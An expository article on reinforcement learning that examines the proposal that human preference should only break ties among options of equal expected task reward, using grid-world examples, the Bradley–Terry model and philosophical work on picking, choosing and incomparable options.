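# Human Preference and Task Reward in Reinforcement Learning: Preference as a Choice Among Tied Options

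## Rewards, optimal actions and two meanings of preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A designer chooses the reward function, the rule that produces this number, and so defines what counts as doing the task well. The people who live or work with the agent usually care about more than that. One person may want a robot to take the quieter corridor, and another may want it to put a mug down with the handle facing outward. Researchers call such wishes preferences, but they also use "preference" for any judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another, including judgements meant only to teach the agent its task.

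In the research poster *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*, Tripathi, Cao and Hayes tried to separate human preference from task reward with a strict rule that a preference can only break ties between options of equal expected reward. Whether that rule is sensible depends on what "equal expected reward" means, as the example of a robot on a very small floor shows.

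### A robot on nine tiles

The floor has three rows of three tiles, and the goal is the tile in the top right corner. The tile the robot stands on is its state. Its actions are up, down, left and right, except where a wall blocks the way. A transition rule gives the next state for each state and action. Here the next state is certain, but in general the rule gives a probability for each possible next state. On a wet floor, for example, the robot might slide sideways one time in ten. Every move earns a reward of −1, except the move onto the goal, which earns +10 and ends the trip.

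The last component is a discount factor, $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81. States, actions, transitions, rewards and the discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

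A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of a trip is the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the expected return of a policy is the average of that sum over whatever chance enters the trip. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected return.

To find one, it helps to score single actions. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. When the next state $s'$ is certain, it satisfies

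$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

If the next state is random, the second term becomes an average over the possible next states. The equation lets one start at the goal and work backwards.

When the robot is on the top middle tile, next to the goal, moving right earns 10 and ends the trip, so $Q^* = 10$. Moving left or down leaves it two moves from the goal, where the most it can still collect is $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, so either move is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2$. The optimal action set $A^*(s)$, which contains every action with the highest $Q^*$ in state $s$, is therefore {right}.

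When the robot is on the centre tile, up and right both lead to a tile next to the goal, and both are worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. Left and down lead to tiles three moves from the goal and are worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 6.2 = 4.58$, so $A^*(s)$ is {up, right}. A robot that always goes up from the centre, one that always goes right and one that tosses a coin to choose between them all have the same expected return.

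Four of the nine tiles have two best actions each, so there are sixteen deterministic optimal policies, and six shortest routes lead from the bottom left corner to the goal. A small change in reward can break a tie. If the tile to the right of the centre is slightly sticky, and stepping onto it gives a reward of −1.1 instead of −1, then moving right from the centre is worth 7.9 and moving up is worth 8, so $A^*(s)$ at the centre shrinks to {up}.

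### Getting the reward from people

The reward for the nine tiles took one sentence to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is not clear how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. So researchers try to learn the reward function from what people do or what they judge to be better.

Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Suppose someone watches the robot go up, up, right, right from the bottom left corner, and asks which rewards would make that route optimal. The original reward would, and so would the same reward with every number doubled, since all the $Q^*$ values double and the best actions stay best. The route would also stay optimal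 if the reward included a penalty for entering tiles in the bottom row, or if it were zero everywhere, which makes every route optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the branch of economics that infers people's tastes from their choices. Every working method adds some assumption that picks out one reward. With such assumptions the approach scales well. Rawat and Rust report that a team used data from 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters, and that the recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

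Learning from pairwise comparisons asks less of people, who only have to recognise good behaviour and need not produce it. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. (The contractors could also answer that the clips were equally good, or that they could not compare them.) A neural network then learned a reward estimate $\hat r$ that predicted the answers, while the agent trained on that estimate. The link between reward and answer is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the estimated reward added up over clip $\sigma$. The chance that a person picks clip 1 over clip 2 is

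$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The predicted choice depends only on the difference in reward. With a difference of 0, a person is equally likely to pick either option. With a difference of 2, the chance of picking the option with more reward is 88%, and with a difference of 5 it is over 99%. On the tiled floor, a shortest route from the centre earns a total reward of 9 without discounting, and a route with a two-move detour earns 7. The model therefore predicts that a person picks the short route over the detour 88% of the time, and is equally likely to pick either of two short routes.

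Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of such feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

### One word for two things

In that experiment, a "preference" was a judgment about which clip better fit the task. Each contractor read a description of the task, one or two sentences long, and judged the clips by it. For comparison, the team also replaced the contractors with a program that always chose the clip that earned more of the task's true reward, which the agent could not see. The program's choices were preferences in the paper's sense, even though it had no tastes and its answers carried information only about the task.

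In reward learning, a preference usually means any judgement that one behaviour is better than another, and the reward function is whatever explains such judgements. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed methods in which comparisons between actions, states or whole trajectories replace the numeric reward. There is some dispute about what the judgements reflect. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, argue that people respond less to the reward collected in a clip than to how far the behaviour in it falls short of optimal. This changes the formula relating preferences to reward, but the comparisons are still evidence about a single reward function.

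The Google Maps work belongs here too, although it looks closer to a matter of taste. According to Rawat and Rust, the estimated function reflects trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Safety and scenery count toward the same total, so enough of one can make up for less of the other.

The second, narrower meaning covers what a particular user likes beyond the task. Tripathi and colleagues contrast it with a "base task specification", the reward function $R$ that defines what counts as doing the task well for any user. In *Breaking the Tie*, a master's thesis that builds on the same idea, Tripathi (2023) observes that most earlier methods define preference as favouring one option over another. That definition does not separate task performance from personal liking, since a person can favour an option for either reason.

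For example, suppose a customer wants a delivery robot to avoid dropping her parcel and to come by the garden path rather than the drive. A system learns both wishes from her comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. She picks a safe delivery over a dropped parcel 99 times in 100 (people misclick), and on a dry day she picks the garden path over the drive 95 times in 100. The formula converts these frequencies into reward differences of about 4.6 for a safe delivery and 2.9 for the garden path. If the garden path then ices over, a robot that maximises the total learned reward keeps using it until the chance of dropping the parcel passes 64%.

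She never asked for that trade. It comes from the formula, which converts how consistently she chooses into an amount of reward, so a firm but trivial liking gets nearly as much reward as a serious requirement. Collecting comparisons that set the two wishes against each other would partly correct this, but the robot would still trade broken parcels against garden paths at a single rate.

The two wishes also differ in whom they apply to. The next customer also wants her parcel intact, but may prefer the drive. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) base their method on this difference in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*. In their kitchen example, the robot must pass the cook every ingredient the recipe needs, and designers often know such requirements in advance. How often the robot should open the cupboards depends on the cook and may change over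 time. They object to the common practice of combining both into one number, and have the robot learn only the part that varies. Even then, a single comparison can be ambiguous. If a user picks the clip in which the robot closes the cupboards and also serves the snacks first, she may care about the cupboards, the snacks or both.

The form of the feedback also does not reveal which kind of wish lies behind it. Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a delivery robot that several scripted users correct in turn in *Who Taught the Robot That?*. A wall with a low gap and a high gap crosses the floor. User A wants the robot to use the low gap, users B and C want it to use the high one, and the robot can deliver the object through either. User H wants the object put down just outside the goal area, so a robot that obeys H fails the task. The robot stores all these corrections in the same format, as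 a state paired with the action it should have taken there. A separate statement of the task is therefore needed to tell that H's wish is of a different kind from A's.

Several recent papers make this distinction under different names. *TacStyle* (2026) separates the task, such as pushing a door, from the style, such as slowly or forcefully. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for AI agents that use software tools, with one reward for the general quality of the work and another for the individual user's preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for household robots, requires that a preference constrain how the robot reaches the goal without replacing the goal. For the task "put the mug on the table", one user may want the handle to face outward and another may want the mug on a coaster. The distinction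 depends partly on wording, since a strict reader could say that a mug on a coaster is not on the table. *LIBERO-PeRM* therefore phrases such tasks loosely enough to cover both outcomes.

"Put the mug on the table" is also a task that the robot either completes or doesn't. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, every successful way of placing the mug has the same return, so the user can have the handle wherever she likes without lowering it. The reward on the tiled floor also includes a penalty for every move. Under a reward like that, an extra motion to turn the handle slightly lowers the return, so the same wish conflicts with the task as the designer wrote it.

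The same goes for the garden path. If it is exactly as long and as safe as the drive, both routes are in $A^*(s)$ and the customer can choose freely. If it is one step longer, $A^*(s)$ contains only the drive, and taking the path because she likes the roses would make the delivery slightly worse. Rawat and Rust note that in a Markov decision process a single action is generically the best one, so exact ties are the exception unless something in the problem, like the symmetry of the nine tiles, produces them. This raises the question of when any choice is left to preference.

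## The definition: preference only breaks ties

The tie-breaker definition comes from two short sources, the undated poster by Tripathi and colleagues and Tripathi's 2023 thesis at the University of Colorado, which Hayes advised. In the thesis, Tripathi credits the idea to a manuscript by Cao and Hayes on what "preference" means in inverse reinforcement learning. Her bibliography gives no date or place of publication for the manuscript, and no public copy seems to exist. Her website lists the thesis but neither the manuscript nor the poster. Readers therefore have to piece the definition together from a few paragraphs in the poster and a few in the thesis.

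### Prescribed, suboptimal and tied

Suppose one option has a higher expected reward than all the others under the base task specification, $R$. A person who takes it is doing what the task requires, so her choice is not evidence of her tastes. If she takes another option, she does the task less well, and Tripathi and colleagues call that behaviour incorrect. A preference that is neither part of the task nor a mistake can therefore exist only where several options have the same expected reward. Her preference is then whatever makes her take one of them over the others.

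The definition depends mostly on the claim that taking a worse option is incorrect. In everyday speech, someone who knowingly gives up a little reward for something she likes has a strong preference, but under the definition she has made an error unless she sees the options as equal.

Tripathi and colleagues give the three classes in words only. With the optimal action set $A^*(s)$, they become:

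- A choice in state $s$ is prescribed if $A^*(s)$ contains exactly one action.
- An action $a$ is suboptimal in state $s$ if $a \notin A^*(s)$.
- Two or more actions are tied in state $s$ if all of them are in $A^*(s)$.

On the top middle tile of the nine-tile floor, moving right is prescribed. On the centre tile, up and right are tied, while left and down are suboptimal.

With $A^*(s)$, only ties for the highest expected reward count. Left and down from the centre tile also have equal expected reward, 4.58 each, so a rule about options with "equivalent" expected reward would, if taken literally, let a person prefer left to down. The comparison also includes future reward. $Q^*$ is calculated as if every action after the present one were optimal, so a person who breaks a tie at one step keeps the full expected return only if her later actions also come from the optimal sets.

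### The task as the person sees it

People often treat options as equal when $R$ does not. Tripathi and colleagues give the example of receiving \$1,000,000 or \$1,000,001. They account for these perceived ties with a second reward function, the human reward $R_H$, which represents the task as the person interprets it.

An observer has to infer $R_H$ from what the person does, and Tripathi and colleagues constrain that inference by requiring that preference must break ties. Whenever the person takes an option that is suboptimal in $R$, the observer concludes that she regards it as equal to the best one and gives both the same value in $R_H$. If someone takes \$1,000,000 over \$1,000,001 because it comes in a nicer envelope, then the extra dollar makes no difference in her $R_H$.

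Comparing $R_H$ with $R$ leads to three cases:

- Identical: the person agrees with the true reward function, and a robot can adapt to her behaviour.
- Admissible: she disagrees with it, but her behaviour still meets the baseline requirements for success.
- Inadmissible: her behaviour does not meet the baseline, and the robot cannot adapt to it.

On the floor with the slightly sticky tile, moving up from the centre is worth 8 and moving right is worth 7.9. Suppose the baseline is a return of 5. A user who always sends the robot up agrees with $R$. A second user sends it right because she likes to see it pass her desk, and her preference is admissible because 7.9 is above the baseline. A third user's preference for sending it left first is inadmissible because the robot can then collect at most 4.58. The poster has no rule for setting the baseline, but in the thesis, Tripathi derives one from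 how much the returns of the best policy vary by chance.

Under the constraint on $R_H$, if every suboptimal choice counts as evidence of a perceived tie, no behaviour can contradict the claim that preferences only break ties. For example, a driver who takes a twenty-minute detour is assumed to have an $R_H$ in which twenty minutes make no difference. That leaves only the baseline to separate acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. Mistakes also count as preferences, because Tripathi assumes that the person knows the environment completely and that any gap between the two rewards is due to preference alone. A user who takes the slow route because she misread the map would count as preferring it.

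### Coffee on the way to work

Tripathi explains the idea with the example of a commuter who wants to buy coffee on the way to work. Shops A and B sell the same products at the same prices and are on equally long routes. Shop A plays loud music in the morning. The commuter wants a calm start to the day, so she goes to B.

Tripathi gives no numbers, but simple ones make the example easier to follow. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each minute of travel subtracts 1. If both routes take 5 minutes, each is worth $10 - 5 = 5$. The routes tie exactly, so the commuter chooses based on her dislike of loud music and loses no value by doing so.

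Now suppose the route past B takes 6 minutes, so it is worth 4. Then $A^*(s)$ contains only A, and a commuter who still goes to B has taken a suboptimal action. Tripathi describes her as perceiving the options as equivalent and preferring B. The tie is only perceived, since A is still better under $R$.

If the route past B takes 12 minutes, it is worth −2, which is worse than skipping the coffee if skipping is worth 0. Tripathi asks whether choosing B would still be reasonable when the detour is very long, and proposes a threshold beyond which a preference is incompatible with the task. With these numbers, it is hard to see how a threshold could allow B.

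A simpler explanation of the 6-minute case is that the commuter may know B takes a minute longer and think the quiet is worth it. If quiet is worth 2 to her, B has a total of 6 and A has 5. She never regards the routes as equal. She gives up some task reward for quiet, which the strict definition rules out.

Her walk to B fits both explanations, but turning off the music in A could show which is right. If a minute makes no difference to her, she should then go to either shop, perhaps at random or out of habit. If she was giving up a minute for the quiet, she should switch to A and stay there. Neither the poster nor the thesis includes such a test.

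### Inside or outside the human reward

The two sources also disagree about where the preference belongs. Tripathi and colleagues require a choice that is suboptimal in $R$ to be equivalent to an optimal one in $R_H$. The commuter's $R_H$ then gives both shops the same value, and her dislike of loud music is in neither reward function.

In her thesis, Tripathi defines the preference as part of $R_H$. She writes that the reward learned from demonstrations models the person's preference, and that a preference can exist only if this reward differs from $R$. If the two are the same, she reasons, the person cannot favour either route, because such a preference "would surface in their reward function". But her coffee example, one page earlier, follows the poster's definition instead.

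The table gives the values of A and B under each reading. Where the preference is inside $R_H$, quiet is worth 2.

| | $R$ (A, B) | $R_H$ with the preference outside (A, B) | $R_H$ with the preference inside (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes take 5 minutes | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 7 |
| The route past B takes 6 minutes | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 |

The two readings classify the exact tie in the first row differently. If the preference is outside $R_H$, the commuter's $R_H$ equals $R$, so she belongs to the identical case even though she has a preference. If the preference is inside $R_H$, identical rewards would mean that she does not care which shop she visits. She does care, so her $R_H$ differs from $R$, and she moves to the admissible case as someone who disagrees with the task, which is odd because she has not given up any reward.

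Her behaviour cannot distinguish values of 5 and 5 from values of 5 and 7, because going to B is optimal under both. This is the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning again. But the difference matters for a robot that fetches her coffee. If the robot maximises the $R_H$ with equal values, it has no reason to choose B and may go to A half the time, so it does not act on the preference its designers wanted it to learn. If it maximises the $R_H$ with 5 and 7, it goes to B until B is more than two minutes further away than A. It then trades quiet against time, as with the customer's garden path.

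In standard decision theory, a person who strictly prefers B to A is not indifferent between them, so it sounds contradictory to say that the commuter finds the shops equivalent and prefers B. Both can be true if she finds them equivalent for the task and prefers B for other reasons. One could write this down with a separate preference reward $P$, which scores B above A but counts only among options tied for best. The robot would then go to B in an exact tie, but no amount of $P$ could justify a longer trip unless someone had decided to count it as a tie. Neither source defines such a $P$, but without something like it we cannot explain why the commuter goes to B at all under the poster's version.

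### Whose preferences are in the task reward?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preferences as an agent's evaluations of one item compared with another. A reward function fits that description well, although so far $R$ has stood for the task and everything else for preference. The reward on the tiled floor, for example, ranks short trips above long ones because a designer wanted short trips.

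This objection has a mathematical version. The reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, and it is one of the assumptions that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, given some assumptions about how to interpret the hypothesis, a reward function can represent a set of goals if and only if the preferences behind them satisfy five axioms.

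Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- For any two prospects, the person ranks one higher or counts them as equal.
- Her rankings are transitive, so if she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, she ranks X above Z.
- Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- If she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.

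The fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, requires roughly that putting the same step before two possible futures shrinks the difference between them by the discount factor. The proof includes an algorithm that turns preferences of this kind into a reward function, so on this account a reward function expresses someone's preferences as numbers.

A designer can even write the numbers so that they leave no room for anyone else's preferences. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a recipe. Take any policy $\pi^*$ that names one action for each state, and set

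$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a = \pi^*(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a task that never ends, following $\pi^*$ earns +1 at every step and any departure from it earns less. Every $A^*(s)$ therefore contains a single action, so the reward determines every choice. Someone who likes shop A could write a reward of this kind for the commute, and acting on the commuter's wish for quiet would then be an error. If the commuter wrote the reward herself, going to B would be the task, even though the shops, routes and music would be the same.

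Tripathi and colleagues can concede all of this, because their definition only needs an $R$ that somebody has fixed in advance for every user, even if it isn't neutral. In the kitchen experiment, for example, the recipe fixes the ingredients and leaves the choice of cupboards to the cook. The definition then separates the wishes of whoever is responsible for the task from those of whoever is using the robot. In a hospital or a warehouse these are usually different people, and it matters whose wishes come first. The distinction is much less useful when a robot's only user also sets its task. And if designers learned $R$ from the users' own comparisons, it already includes those users' tastes, so the definition can't start from a task reward that is separate from their preferences.

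The designer must also specify how rewards are combined into a value. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that work on the reward hypothesis takes the expected, cumulative, discounted sum of rewards as the default form of value. Under that rule, a certain reward of 5 ties with a coin toss between 0 and 10, so a user who hates gambling can choose the certain 5 by preference. If the rule also penalises risk, it prescribes the certain 5, even though the rewards are the same.

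### Picking without a reason

Even with the task fixed, a tie may be an odd place to look for preferences. In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, where differences in people's preferences determine which option they take, from picking, where people are indifferent and take one anyway. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in "Picking vs. Choosing" that people may do a lot of picking in the grocery store and even in the voting booth.

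Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of a person who may take only one candy from a bowl of apparently identical ones. She cites Leibniz, who thought that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", since a choice needs a reason. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, says that when reasons do not single out one option, the person falls back on some causal process unrelated to reasons.

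The tie-breaker definition leads to a dilemma. If two options are equal in every respect that matters to a person, she has no reason to take one over the other, so her pick is arbitrary and shows no preference. If she does have a reason to take one over the other, they were not equal to her.

The options are equal in $R$, but $R$ measures only the task. Two routes can take equally long and differ in noise, so the commuter can choose B for a reason that $R$ leaves out. Richard Pettigrew discusses a far more serious case in a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays. When the evidence for and against a defendant is evenly balanced, courts acquit, because society would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. There is still a weighty reason, then, to break the tie one way. Besides, Tripathi and colleagues claim only that preference *can* exist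 where expected rewards are equal. They treat a tie as necessary for a preference, but nothing in the poster makes it sufficient.

An observer still has to tell choosing from picking, and consistency is not a reliable sign of choosing. Someone who picks at random will vary from day to day, but people also adopt rules for picking. Pettigrew describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can from a shelf of nearly identical soups. She adopted the rule because she was indifferent and had to take something, but someone who inferred her preferences from her choices would conclude that she firmly prefers the left-hand can. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser took such habits to refute revealed preference theory, which infers people's preferences from their choices, much as inverse reinforcement learning does.

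An observer could learn a little by rearranging the shelf. If the shopper takes whichever can is now on the left, she is choosing by position rather than by soup. Raising the price of the left-hand can would reveal more. A shopper with no reason for her rule should drop it to save a few pennies, while a commuter who wants quiet might well walk an extra minute. A person's willingness to pay more for B is the best evidence that they prefer it, but the price difference also ends the exact tie, so the strict definition counts paying for B as suboptimal. Using this evidence requires accepting perceived ties as well.

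If the cans really are tied, a robot that copies the shopper's habit loses no task reward. It does harm only if it mistakes the habit for a liking, adds it to its reward, and then passes over a cheaper can on the right.

### Options that are not equal either

A tie means that two options are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some pairs of options are not tied even though neither option is better, and he called such options incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) sets out a test for them, the small-improvement argument, which she traces to Ronald de Sousa. The test applies to two options of which neither is better. If slightly improving one of them does not make it better than the other, the two were not equally good, because any improvement would have broken a tie.

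Chang applies this to careers as a corporate lawyer and as a philosopher, which she describes so that neither seems better. Then she adds \$1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The legal career is now better than it was, but it does not seem to follow that it is better than the philosophical one.

Chang considers the objection that one of the careers is better, or that they are exactly equal, and we cannot tell which. She responds with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Someone tastes a sharp Sumatra coffee and a soothing jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better to her than the first, but not better than the coffee. The taster is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

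For careers, where nobody has that kind of authority, Chang offers a more abstract argument. The legal career is worse than the philosophical one if its salary is low enough, and better if its salary is high enough. If a single dollar can never take it from worse to better, then at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers cannot be equal at that salary, because fifty cents less would then make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better after all. This closely resembles the puzzle about how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald, and some philosophers think "better than" is merely vague in such cases, but Chang argues that it is not.

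A reward function cannot represent an incomparable pair. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if $Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,b)$, then $Q^*(s,a) + \varepsilon > Q^*(s,b)$ for every bonus $\varepsilon > 0$. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out, accepting the reward hypothesis therefore means that a reward function can encode only goals that reject incomparability.

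Suppose a robot's task is to bring a woman a drink she will enjoy. Its designer has to assign each drink a reward, and gives coffee and jasmine tea 5 each. They are tied, so she can have whichever she likes. Then a more fragrant jasmine tea becomes available, with a reward of 5.1. The set of optimal actions, $A^*(s)$, now contains only serving the new tea, so a request for coffee is suboptimal even though she thinks the new tea is no better than the coffee.

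Counting near ties as ties can work for a single improvement, but not for two in a row. If differences of up to 1 count as ties, she can again choose the coffee, but the two jasmines are also tied, even though she clearly thinks one is better. More careful numbers fix this. With the coffee at 5.05 and a tolerance of 0.07, the new jasmine beats the old one and neither beats the coffee. But suppose there are three jasmines, each better than the last, and the coffee is neither better nor worse than any of them. With a tolerance of $\tau$, the first and third jasmines must be more than $2\tau$ apart, while the coffee must be within $\tau$ of both, which is impossible.

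Two separate scores, one for sharpness and one for fragrance, would represent these comparisons correctly. The coffee would score (3, 0) and the three jasmines (0, 3), (0, 4) and (0, 5), and one drink would be better than another only if it scored at least as high on both and higher on one. Each jasmine would then be better than the one before it, and none would be better or worse than the coffee. But there would no longer be a single $R$. The woman would choose freely among the drinks that have no better alternative, and those drinks need not be equal on either score.

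Tripathi and colleagues could answer that the difficulty comes from what people value, not from the tasks they give robots. That answer is fair for a commute that $R$ measures in minutes, since two 5-minute routes really are tied on time. It is less convincing for the drinks, because pleasing the woman is the task.

Incomparable options may also call for a different response from the robot. Chang thinks the options in many hard cases can be compared. She argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, one option can be "on a par" with another. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore uses "incomparable" only for pairs with none of these four relations, and "incommensurable" for the wider class. If she is right, a person might still have a justified way of choosing between two careers, though Chang leaves open how. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason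 to Choose* identifies hard cases partly by the fact that arbitrary picking seems wrong in them. A robot can toss a coin between two equally long corridors without wronging anyone. But if its reward function gives two careers the same number, it may also toss a coin between them, when the person would want to decide for herself.

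## Exact ties: how often they occur and how to choose within them

We can calculate whether two routes across a floor tie, though it is hard to tell whether two careers do. Suppose the robot's floor grows from three by three tiles to five by five, with the same rewards. The goal is now four moves up and four moves right from the bottom left corner, and the robot can make these eight moves in any order. That gives $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ shortest routes, all with the same return. A ten-by-ten floor has 48,620 such routes.

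Optimal policies outnumber routes because a policy also specifies an action for tiles the robot never reaches. Sixteen of the 25 tiles have two best actions each, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ deterministic optimal policies.

### Any choice within the optimal set is free

All of these policies take an action from $A^*(s)$ in every state. With a discount factor below 1, a policy is optimal from every starting state if and only if it does this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this result the fundamental theorem of MDPs. To see why such a policy is optimal, suppose the robot takes an action from $A^*(s)$ now and behaves optimally afterwards. It loses nothing, by the definition of $Q^*$. Applying the same argument at each step shows that it still loses nothing if it takes such actions for $n$ steps before behaving optimally, and discounting shrinks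 any later loss by a factor of $\gamma^n$. Tossing a coin between tied actions also loses nothing, as on the nine tiles.

The choices in different states are therefore independent. If an agent can switch from up to right on either of two tiles without losing reward, it can switch on both without losing reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) reports a small example with two states and four policies, in which any reward that gives three of the policies equal value must give the fourth that value too.

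Without discounting, the rule can fail. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and there is no time limit. Every move on every tile then has $Q^* = 1$, because the robot can still reach the goal afterwards. A robot that paces between two tiles forever therefore takes only actions from $A^*(s)$ but never earns the reward. A deadline fixes this if the state includes the number of moves left. With a deadline of 20 moves on the 25 tiles, the robot has 12 moves to spare and can use them wherever the user likes.

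### What a learner does when nobody chooses

A robot has to choose between tied actions even if nobody has told it what the user likes, and the usual defaults favor some routes over others. Suppose it tosses a coin on every tile with two best actions. It takes the route straight up the left edge and along the top one time in 16, because after four tosses the remaining moves are forced. A route that stays away from the top and right edges until its seventh move needs seven tosses, so the robot takes it one time in 128.

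Many learning methods add a small bonus for acting randomly, which helps the agent explore, and then reduce the bonus towards zero. In the limit, this selects one of the many optimal policies. On the 25 tiles, without discounting, that policy takes each of the 70 routes equally often. On a tile where the goal is one move up and four moves right, it goes up one time in five, because one of the five remaining routes starts that way.

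*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a variant of this method converges to the coin-tossing policy instead. The variant estimates action values with one bonus and acts with a larger one, and the two bonuses shrink to zero at different speeds. In a three-state example, the ordinary method ended up always taking one of two tied actions in the first state, while the variant took both equally often.

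Their result also suggests a way to put preference into a tie without a second reward function. The bonus can reward closeness to any reference policy, not only the uniformly random one. The variant then converges to the reference policy with the suboptimal actions removed. Suppose that on the centre tile of the small floor, a user sends the robot left 60% of the time, up 30%, right 5% and down 5%. Only up and right are optimal there, so the robot would go up 86% of the time and right 14%. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports a similar limit, the optimal policy closest to the one that training started from. So if nobody chooses a reference policy, the initial policy may break the tie.

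Tied policies can also differ in risk. In another example from Jhaveri and colleagues, one action always gives a return of 2 and the other gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. A user could care a great deal which one the robot takes.

### Random rewards almost never tie

The 70 routes tie because every move has exactly the same reward. Suppose instead that each tile has its own reward for entering it. From the centre of the nine-tile floor, the robot can reach the goal through the top middle tile, with reward $r_1$, or through the right middle tile, with reward $r_2$. The two routes tie only if $r_1 = r_2$. If we plot all possible pairs of rewards as points in a square, the ties form its diagonal, and a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing on that line.

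The general argument is the same in more dimensions. Let $f_\pi(s)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to visit state $s$. The policy's return is then a weighted sum of the rewards, and two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ tie exactly when

$$\sum_s \big(f_\pi(s) - f_{\pi'}(s)\big)\, r(s) = 0.$$

If the two policies visit states differently, at least one weight is nonzero, so the solutions form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many of these hyperplanes, which together have zero volume. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves this for rewards drawn from any continuous distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that, for any given discount factor, almost every reward function has a unique optimal pattern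 of visits from each state.

This seems to contradict Jhaveri and colleagues, who begin by stating that generic Markov decision processes have many optimal policies. The claim is false in the mathematical sense of "generic", at least for policies that visit different states, but it fairly describes the problems that researchers write down.

How often exact ties occur therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from. A neural network trained on people's comparisons produces values like 7.9134 and 7.9127, and nothing makes two different routes score exactly the same. With a learned reward, preference would almost never affect the choice under the strict tie-breaker definition.

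### Rewards that people write often tie

Designers use a few round numbers. If a designer picked a value for each of the two tiles next to the goal independently from 100 equally likely values, the two values would match one time in 100. In practice she is likely to give both tiles the same value on purpose, because she has no reason to treat them differently.

Sparse rewards, which are given only for reaching a goal, also produce ties, as with the mug on the table. But some of that freedom may be unintended. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a common case in which a designer's first priority is reaching a goal and her second is reaching it quickly. If she leaves speed out of $R$, a user who likes slow scenic routes may choose them, which the designer never meant to allow.

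Other ties remain under any change to the rewards of states. If two actions always lead to the same next state, such as pressing a lift button with the left hand or the right, the agent visits the same states either way, so no reward on states can separate them, though a reward on actions could.

Symmetry is easily broken. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a square grid where each step has a reward of -1 and the agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Suppose the nine tiles follow these rules, with no discounting, four equally likely random directions, and walls that leave the robot where it is. Up and right still tie on the bottom left and centre tiles by symmetry, since those tiles lie on the diagonal that leads to the goal.

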